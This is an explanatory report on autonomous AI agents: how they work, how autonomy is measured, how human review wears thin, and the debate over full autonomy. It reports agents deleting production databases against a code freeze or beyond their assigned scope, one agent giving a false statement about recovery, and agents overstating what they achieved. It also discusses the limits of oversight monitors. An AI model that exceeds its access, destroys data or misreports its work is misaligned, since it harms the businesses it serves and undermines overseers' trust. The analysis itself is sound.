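# Autonomous AI agents with little human oversight: job loss, cyberattack and unclear liability

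## What an AI agent is and how it differs from earlier software

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions through other software. A person states the goal in plain language, for example "deal with this customer's complaint" or "find out why the website is slow". The agent then searches files, runs programs, sends messages or makes payments until it reaches the goal or stops. Agents grew out of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which only answer the user, and large software companies began selling them in earnest in 2024. They now write code, handle customer service and shop for consumers, often with nobody checking each step. Firms buy them to save labour, but an unchecked agent can pay the wrong person or follow a thief's instructions before anyone notices, and the people it harms may struggle to find out who owes them compensation.

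### The agent loop

At the centre of an agent is a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from enormous amounts of text and produces text in response to text. On its own it can do nothing except write. A second and quite ordinary program, which engineers call a scaffold, turns it into an agent. The scaffold holds a list of tools (functions such as "look up an order" or "send an email") and carries text back and forth between the model and those tools. A run goes like this:

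1. A person, or an automatic trigger such as an incoming email, supplies the goal. The scaffold adds the builder's standing instructions and a description of each tool.
2. The model writes a plan, or at least a next step.
3. The model makes a tool call. It produces a line of structured text that names one tool and fills in the inputs, for example the refund function with an order number and an amount.
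4. The scaffold runs the tool. At this point text becomes an action.
5. The scaffold adds the result, which may be data or an error message, to the record of the task and feeds the record back to the model.
6. The model revises the plan in the light of the result and makes another tool call.

The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call, or when the run reaches a limit on time or the amount of text. A builder can also add an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person agrees to the next action, but the loop works without one.

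Most of what can go wrong with an agent happens through its tool calls. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, describes a benchmark that counts a response as correct only if the model chose all the right tools with all the right inputs, or if the task needed no tool and the model called none. So an agent can err by using the wrong tool, using the right tool with the wrong input, or calling a tool when none was needed.

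### One refund, handled three ways

A customer might write to an online shop because her kettle arrived with a cracked lid. She is moving house on Friday, so she wants a refund, not a replacement, and she thinks the shop charged her twice for delivery.

A fixed script shows her a form with a menu of reasons instead of reading the message. It then applies rules that a programmer wrote beforehand, such as refunding the price of an item if the order is less than 30 days old and the reason is "damaged". This works for the kettle, but the delivery charge has no menu entry, so the script ignores it or puts the case in a queue for staff. Scripts can make expensive errors, and one with a misplaced decimal point will overpay every customer until somebody notices. But the errors repeat exactly, and a programmer can find the line that caused them. A script cannot cope with situations that its programmer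 did not foresee. Lassiter and Bent report the same limit in systems built purely from condition-and-action rules, which work only in situations that their designers fully considered in advance.

A chatbot can pick out both complaints in the message, explain the returns policy and draft a courteous reply, but it cannot open the order or move money. Its typical error is a false statement, such as promising a delivery refund that the shop does not offer. This can harm the shop, but a person still has to act on the statement before any money leaves the account.

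An agent with access to the order system, the policy documents, the payment system and email can close the case. It looks up the order, finds two delivery charges, compares them with the price list, calls the refund tool for the kettle and the extra charge, cancels the automatic replacement and writes to the customer. No programmer wrote that sequence. If the lookup returns two kettle orders, the agent can compare the dates or ask the customer which one she means.

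The agent can also refund the wrong order. It may pay twice because the first payment call timed out and the record does not show whether the money went through. It may accept a doctored photograph of the lid, or apply last year's returns policy because the search tool returned that document. An early mistake stays in the record, and later steps build on it. Small differences in wording can change what the model produces, so the agent may handle the same request differently the next day, which makes its faults harder to reproduce than a script's. The shop can reinstate a cancelled replacement in a minute, but sending money to a fraudster's account is closer to an irreversible action, one whose effects are impossible or very difficult to undo.

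Scripts are still useful because they are cheaper and more predictable than agents for handling thousands of identical cases. A shop can also combine the two by letting an agent read the messages while a script refuses any refund above a set amount.

Several parties stand behind the refund:

- The model developer trains the underlying model.
- The agent builder turns the model into an agent by adding tools, instructions and memory.
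- The deployer, here the shop, puts the agent to work in its own business.
- The user asks for the agent's services. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define the user as whoever issues the initial request, and they allow that this may be another AI agent.
- A third party is anyone the agent harms who has no contract with the developer, the builder or the deployer, such as a stranger whose bank details the agent confused with the customer's.

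One company can fill several of these roles. For example, a shop that buys access to a model and writes its own scaffold is both builder and deployer. When different companies fill the roles, each lacks information that the others have. The developer has never seen the shop's returns policy, and the shop cannot inspect how the developer trained the model.

### Why no definition is agreed

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without settling on one meaning. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven influential definitions. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, including a thermostat. A much narrower definition, from Shavit and colleagues in 2023, requires actions that keep contributing to a goal over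 an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Of the refund script and the refund agent, only the agent meets this narrower definition.

Companies that sell agents also define them differently. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, "systems where LLMs [large language models] dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's definition depends on whether the system does the work without the customer, while Anthropic's depends on whether the language model controls the order of the steps. If a programmer fixes the sequence "read email, classify complaint, issue refund" and uses a language model only to classify, the system plausibly meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

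The disagreement over what counts as an agent makes test results impossible to compare, because researchers apply the same label to a system that merely calls a tool, one that pursues an objective over many steps and one that changes its behaviour with experience. It also confuses users. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. Some hesitated to type a request at all because they could not tell how much the agent would do in response.

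Both pairs of authors avoid the problem by treating agency as a matter of degree along several scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four scales, all of which appear in their general description of agents as systems able to take increasingly complex and impactful goal-directed action, across multiple domains, with limited external control.

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. At the bottom of the scale, a system can act only as its principal (the person or group directing it) dictates.
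- Efficacy concerns how much effect the system has on its surroundings. A refund agent that can only read orders has little of it, and one that can make payments has more.
- Goal complexity separates "refund this order" from "bring down the number of complaints about kettles", which an agent would have to break into many smaller goals.
- Generality is the range of fields in which the system can work.

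A real system can rate high on one scale and low on another, so the paper describes each system with an "agentic profile". Two of its examples are AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, and Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaGo chooses its own moves but can only play Go. Waymo's cars are almost as narrow in what they can do, but their errors can kill people.

Lassiter and Bent's five dimensions partly overlap with these. Both schemes include autonomy and goal-directed behaviour, and environmental interaction corresponds roughly to efficacy. Lassiter and Bent omit generality and add learning and adaptation, and temporal coherence, which means that the system keeps its memory, context and intent consistent over time. Temporal coherence matters in practice because a refund agent that has lost the words "no replacement" by its fortieth step will send a second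 kettle anyway.

### Levels of autonomy

Of these properties, autonomy affects risk most directly and is the easiest for a company to adjust. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and they describe five levels based on the user's role. Their example is an agent that researches the economic effects of AI. The table applies the levels to the refund desk.

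| Level and user's role | How user and agent divide the work | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request | A clerk handles the case and has the agent find the order |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any time | The agent checks the charges while the clerk rings the courier |
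| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and seeks the user's preferences and feedback | The agent proposes how to treat a faulty batch, and the clerk comments |
| 4. Approver | The agent does the work, and the user consents to particular actions | The clerk approves each refund above $100 |
| 5. Observer | The agent does the work, and the user watches | A manager reads the log at the end of the day |

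The move from collaborator to consultant is larger than it sounds. A collaborator can edit the agent's work directly or take over from it, while a consultant may only be able to pause the agent, send it messages and ask for changes.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intended action. Agency depends heavily on the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can use only a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. One that has a web browser and a code editor but asks for approval before acting has high agency and low autonomy. A shop worried about its agent can therefore remove the payment tool or require approval before the agent uses it.

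There is a strong case for treating an agent's autonomy as a design choice. A very capable agent can still stop for approval before every action, and a weak one can safely run alone on simple, well-scoped work. But the level intended at the design stage may not match how people use the agent. A clerk who approves 400 refunds a shift without reading them is effectively an observer, even if the design calls for an approver. Finding out how much autonomy users really grant therefore requires records of use. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who adapt their scale from the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, add that the field has no standard way of measuring autonomy.

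### How long a task an agent can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it as the "50%-task-completion time horizon", or 50% horizon for short: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and times them. It then runs each model six times on every task, inside a scaffold with tools, and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

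P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon measures difficulty. It is not the time for which an agent can run unattended, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

The horizon has grown very fast, from about 50 minutes for the best models in March 2025 to about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 later that year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that too conservative. By then METR's test had nearly run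 out of hard tasks, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours.

On November 20, 2026, METR published a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures fit the earlier record, since going from 50 minutes to 40 hours in 20 months is a 48-fold increase, or about five and a half doublings. By Cotra's account, the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

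A 50% success rate is of limited use to a shop, though. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises METR's risk report of May 2026, which put the public frontier at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%. Those two figures give a b of two thirds in the formula, which implies 99% success on tasks that take a person about 44 seconds. METR does not publish a 99% figure, because it would need many more short tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result, so the 44 seconds only illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. Failures are also concentrated in particular tasks. METR found that, among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and varied on the rest. A deployer who learns which tasks an agent handles reliably can therefore get a much better success rate than the average.

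Outside statisticians have tested the measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes the early growth less impressive but largely doesn't affect the recent growth, because difficulty rises almost regularly with task length above half an hour. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic timing error could make the horizons themselves too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The pace of growth is therefore more certain than any single figure,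 and the November figures are based mostly on estimated human times.

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains why such tasks overstate the models' general ability. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where software can check success. For the November update, METR added work that calls for judgment, which the original tasks leave out. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Faisal notes, however, that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier was clearly below it.

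Figures from inside the AI companies show a similar gap. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. Two months later, the company released results on its researchers' real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. Finishing nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks implies a horizon of a few hours, compared with a work week on METR's tasks.

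Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from company data that agents complete real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Naam's comparison depends on converting general benchmark scores into time horizons, and some of the tasks that staff give agents may be impossible for anyone. Naam discusses both objections. Even a generous allowance for them would leave a large gap, and METR itself warns that its tasks are much cleaner than paid work. The company data are the better guide for a firm deciding which tasks to give agents now. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that the best agent scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects.

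### Agents in ordinary hands

Use is heaviest among programmers and AI researchers. OpenAI's researchers run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and the heaviest users have computing bills of up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. Sellers' announcements are a poor guide to use in the rest of the economy because they can reflect sales targets rather than actual deployments. The software company Salesforce, for example, aimed to have a billion agents deployed by the end of 2025, according to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.

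Consumers did not adopt agents in large numbers until the autumn of 2026. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up its personal agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). That figure counts accounts and doesn't measure how many people use them. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September for its more expensive subscriptions and opened them to customers who pay $20 a month on December 2, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases on its own initiative, using the accounts its user has connected.

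The parties are different for consumer agents. OpenAI both develops the model behind Dots and builds the agents themselves, and a person who uses one at home has no deployer in between, such as a shop with a returns policy. The user decides, usually alone, which accounts the agent can reach. A trader who ships goods on a Dot's mistaken order may have no contract with OpenAI.

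## How human supervision of agents becomes thin

Anyone who sets up an agent also settles, on purpose or by leaving the default settings alone, how much of its work a person will check. The usual arrangements run from close supervision to none:

1. A person approves every action. The agent proposes a tool call, stops at an approval gate and waits.
2. A person approves some actions. The deployer names the ones that need consent, such as refunds above $100, and the rest go through.
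3. A person watches and interrupts. The agent keeps working while somebody follows its progress and can stop or redirect it.
4. A person reviews afterwards, by reading a log or checking the finished work, and undoes whatever is still reversible.
5. Nobody checks. Errors come to light when a customer complains or the accounts fail to balance.

The biggest loss of protection comes between the second level, where a person must approve the agent's actions, and the third, where the person only watches. If the reviewer steps away, an agent that needs approval has to wait, while one that is only being watched carries on.

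Many products let the user move down this list by changing a setting. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can read files freely but has to ask before it edits one or runs a command, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents the safety features of agents on the market. With auto-approval on, it takes many steps without asking. The index therefore rates its autonomy as a range, from level 1 to level 4. When a firm buys such a product, its employees may end up choosing the form of supervision themselves.

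Some users have gone further and put an agent in charge of other agents. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a "manager agent" that delegates to helpers, checks their output and passes on only the decisions that a human must make. Osmani thinks people who work this way may already be running hundreds or thousands of agents.

### The cost of checking

Suppose that an agent takes 600 actions an hour, one every six seconds, and that a person needs 10 seconds to review each. The figures are invented, but the calculation works for any agent:

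reviewer hours per agent hour = actions per hour × share reviewed × seconds per review / 3,600

If the person reviews every action, the result is 600 × 1 × 10 / 3,600, or about 1.67, so each hour of the agent's work takes 100 minutes to review. At a wage of $30 an hour, the firm pays the reviewer $50 for that time. The agent also slows from 600 actions an hour to 225, because it waits 10 seconds for approval after every six seconds of work.

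A firm that bought the agent to save labour is unlikely to accept this for long. It can have people review a smaller share of the agent's actions. If one action in ten needs approval, the reviewer spends 10 minutes on each agent hour and can cover six agents. The firm can also keep the rule that a person approves everything, but give that person more agents or cut the staff who used to share the reviewing. A person supervising 20 such agents has 12,000 actions to approve every hour, which leaves 0.3 seconds for each. A smaller share is visible in the agent's settings, but shorter reviews are much harder to spot because the log still records a human approval beside every action.

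Ten seconds is also too little time to review many actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but it starts a script that can contain any code. Users would have to read the script to know what they are agreeing to.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

People who approve many requests in a row gradually stop paying attention to them, which engineers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Users who had stopped reading the requests could produce that rate, but so could attentive users if only 7% of the requests were bad.

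*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of things going wrong with AI agents and finds that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, often through a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode", because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases the request lacked the information the user needed to make an informed choice. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often auto-approval ends badly, but they do show that people have understandable reasons for choosing it.

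Repeated approval may therefore be weak evidence of what users want. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval can reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that learned from such approvals could give an agent standing permission to do things a user approved only because they were tired.

Reviewers who do check an agent's work can still be affected by automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI.

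The laboratory study *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen with agents. The researchers asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Depending on the condition, the agent's code was correct, visibly failed the checks, or contained a "silent" defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers recorded what participants clicked, where they looked and how confident they felt. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Many had checked the code too generally to expose the defect, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

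In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, the same researchers heard that people check a system's work less once it has done well. One person described examining the work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." This can be a sensible way to save effort on unimportant work, but some interviewees did not notice they had stopped checking until something visibly went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

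Experts also tend to follow an agent's choices. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, an Anthropic study from October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts a realistic statistical problem and a coding agent. Four analytical decisions each had two defensible options, and a coin flip, unknown to the analysts, determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked afterwards to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

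Both options were reasonable, so the analysts were not wrong to agree with the agent, and they may have been persuaded. The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect (17 percentage points), which could be due to chance. Even so, the result is awkward for any firm that counts an expert's signature as an independent check, because most of the analysts would probably have signed the opposite decisions if the agent had leaned the other way.

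Long use may also erode the skill that checking requires. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, its operators get less practice and lose track of the situation, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Much of the supporting evidence comes from older kinds of automation and from chatbots, and research on people who supervise agents is still new. But the mechanism is plausible, and one interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* complained that their coding skills were "getting rusty".

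A firm can check whether approvals have become a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. A firm can also slip deliberately wrong proposals into the queue, with the actions blocked to prevent harm, and count how many the reviewers catch.

### What usage records show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on how people supervise agents. It draws partly on records from Claude Code, which let the researchers follow whole working sessions, but only in one product. Its other source is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models. This sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers could see each call only in isolation. To protect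 privacy, Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the material.

In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something needs correcting.

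Experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. They interrupt about 9% of turns, and an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that someone has caught an error. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users follow the same pattern, they step in with context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

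Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest ones grew quickly. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Thinner supervision does not necessarily mean worse results. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

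In the API sample, about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower on the most complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest (87%). Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits because Claude sometimes identified a human where there was none. Someone counted as involved may also have set the task without ever looking at the action.

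The study has other limits. It covers one company's models, and nearly half of the API calls came from software engineering, where errors are unusually easy to test for and reverse. Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later, so the study may make supervision look thinner than it was. It also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and many of the riskiest actions appeared to be security tests.

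Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides newer figures from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

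The agent also produced an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take a person 10 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Experts, who were best equipped to check the work, had the most to read. Their instructions typically led to 12 actions and 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. Expertise mattered most in sessions that ran into trouble, where 15% of the experts' sessions still ended in a success that Anthropic could verify, compared with 4% of the novices'. If long reliance on agents does erode expertise, as Mitchell and her co-authors fear, users will become worse at rescuing these sessions.

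The later report does not update the auto-approval figures. It also leaves out non-interactive use, in which software starts the agent and no person takes part in the conversation. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity. Both data sets therefore have the least information on the work that people supervise least, and both predate the models that can finish a week-long task. Anthropic has since proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that AI companies regularly publish figures on how well they oversee their own agents.

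### Replacing the human approver with software

If people approve nearly everything, a second AI model might make better decisions. Anthropic added this option to Claude Code in March 2026 as "auto mode". Actions that only read information and edits inside the user's project folder go ahead at once. A separate model checks all other actions. It receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so those cannot lead it to a bad decision. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops and calls in the user.

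In Anthropic's tests, the approver wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, but it let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In these misses, the approver usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not give permission to overwrite the project's history.

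The test set also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because it contains only those that an employee refused or somebody flagged later. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission requests, but arguably a step backwards for those who were checking every action carefully. The second group is probably small, given the evidence on fatigue.

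Software supervision may itself become less dependable. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most capable AI models are losing several of the properties that make monitoring possible.

### The dispute over full autonomy

Some researchers want a firm limit on how much control people give up. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank agents in five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses tools and decides whether to continue. At the top, it can write and run its own code beyond any limits set in advance, which they call full autonomy.

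The paper bases its argument on a comparison of benefits and risks for 14 values, including privacy, efficiency and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since a more independent agent can save its user more work, but so do the risks to safety, security and privacy. At lower levels of autonomy, developers control what code the agent can reach, so they can stop it from sending data to outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a way to send data out that nobody foresaw. The paper finds no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify this risk. It also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and only human cross-checking exposed the error.

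They argue that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human abilities, despite the objection that it would have to be fully autonomous and could help solve problems such as climate change and hunger. A more practical difficulty is where to draw the line. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, which would place them at the top of the scale even when a user approves every command. Feng and colleagues would call that arrangement low autonomy. The paper also compares risks by reasoning from the literature and product descriptions, so it cannot show how much more harm each level causes.

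Anthropic takes a different view in its February study. It argues that oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which does not require a person to approve every action. It opposes rules that would require such approval, saying they would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents and stands to gain from looser rules, but the arithmetic and the research on fatigue support it on this point. If a law required 600 approvals an hour, people would mostly click through them without reviewing the actions.

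Neither side defends an agent that nobody can stop, and Mitchell and colleagues accept "semi-autonomous" agents that remain under some human control. In practice, the two sides disagree about how much protection merely being able to intervene provides. It works well when errors are visible and reversible, as they often are in programming. It works badly for the silent defects that participants missed in *Looks Fine to Me*, because nothing prompts the supervisor to step in. If an agent pays a refund into a stranger's account, even a supervisor who notices a minute later may be too late.

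Irreversible actions therefore need a check beforehand, and there may be few enough of them for a person to review each one. If the 0.8% in Anthropic's sample held for the hypothetical agent with its 600 actions an hour, about five actions an hour would be irreversible. A reviewer could spend five minutes on each and use 25 minutes, a quarter of the time needed to glance at everything. This saves time only if the right five are picked out, which is the hard part of deciding where to put approval gates.

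## How agents cause losses by their own mistakes

An agent can cost its deployer a great deal of money even without an attacker. It may misread a document, take an unwanted shortcut, or assume that another agent will do a check that never gets done. Long tasks are the riskiest, because an agent that works for hours takes hundreds of actions and a single bad one can spoil the result.

### How small error rates compound

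Suppose that each step of a task succeeds with probability p, and that an error at one step makes an error at the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that an agent completes n steps without any error is then

P(no error) = p^n

At 99% success per step, a 100-step task finishes without error about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, the figure is about 90%.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
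|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting an agent's error rate per step to a tenth lets it take on a task ten times as long with the same chance of making no mistakes. A short demonstration can mislead a buyer, because an agent with a 1% error rate per step gets through most ten-step demonstrations without a mistake but fails most 100-step jobs.

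The formula assumes that errors are independent, but real errors tend to cluster because a wrong fact in the agent's record causes more errors in later steps. Clustering concentrates the harm in fewer runs. A hundred runs of 100 steps at a 1% error rate contain 100 errors on average. If the errors are independent, they spoil about 63 runs. If each spoiled run contains five errors, only 20 runs are spoiled, but each is in a worse state.

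A more serious objection is that agents notice and repair many of their mistakes. A coding agent, for example, can run tests and try again if they fail. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but fixes 90% of those errors, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%. If it fixes half, the chance is 61%.

METR's time horizons for May 2026 are 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%. The longer tasks are eight times as long, so if errors simply compounded, agents would complete 0.8^8, or 17%, of them, about a third of the actual 50%. The difference could arise because agents repair some of their own mistakes, or because failures are concentrated in particular tasks. Both horizons come from a fitted curve, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that compounding step-by-step error rates underestimates how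 often agents complete long tasks.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers could cover agents, reports that agents are becoming more capable faster than they are becoming consistent, robust and predictable. METR's risk report of May 2026 found judgment and reliability "significantly weaker" than other abilities, according to the summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. On tasks where an agent could not improve its score bit by bit, it made critical errors, found reasons to do an easier version of the work and overstated what it had achieved. An agent that reports success on unfinished work is not going to repair it, so self-repair should be trusted most where software gives quick and accurate feedback, and much less where the work calls for judgment.

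### Two deleted databases

The loss from an agent's mistake also depends on whether the damage can be repaired. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs from a customer's description. The agent had access to his live database and deleted it, even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. By his account, the deletion removed records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, could not restore them, but he tried one and it worked. *Cursor AI deletes PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* places the deletion in a pattern of similar failures.

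The freeze was an instruction in a conversation and did not change the agent's access to the database. In October 2025, Replit's head of developer relations announced that the company would keep deleted databases for seven days, during which its support staff could restore them (Palmer, 2025).

The second company, PocketOS, makes software for car-rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent built by Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. During a routine task, it ran into a credential mismatch. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that the agent tried to fix the problem, without asking for help, by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

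The agent's task was confined to staging, but Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that it had found a long-lived access token for the whole account on a developer's machine. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard could reverse the deletion within 48 hours. The agent used an older programming interface, where the deletion ran immediately and could not be undone, as Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog. Within nine seconds, it had deleted the production database and the backups stored with it.

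PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published an explanation from the agent. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence because the model writes it afterwards, but a wrong guess about which systems shared the volume would fit the known facts.

At first, the newest backup PocketOS could restore was three months old, and the company and its customers faced about 30 hours of disruption. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full. Railway now also delays deletions through its programming interface by 48 hours, and it is reconsidering how much a single token should allow.

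Many accounts of the PocketOS database deletion leave out that the data was later restored. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) mentions the three-month-old copy but not the restored data, and *Cursor AI deletes PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that recent data was lost. The lasting harm was the disruption and the cost of dealing with it, but anyone adding up losses from press reports could easily record a destroyed database instead.

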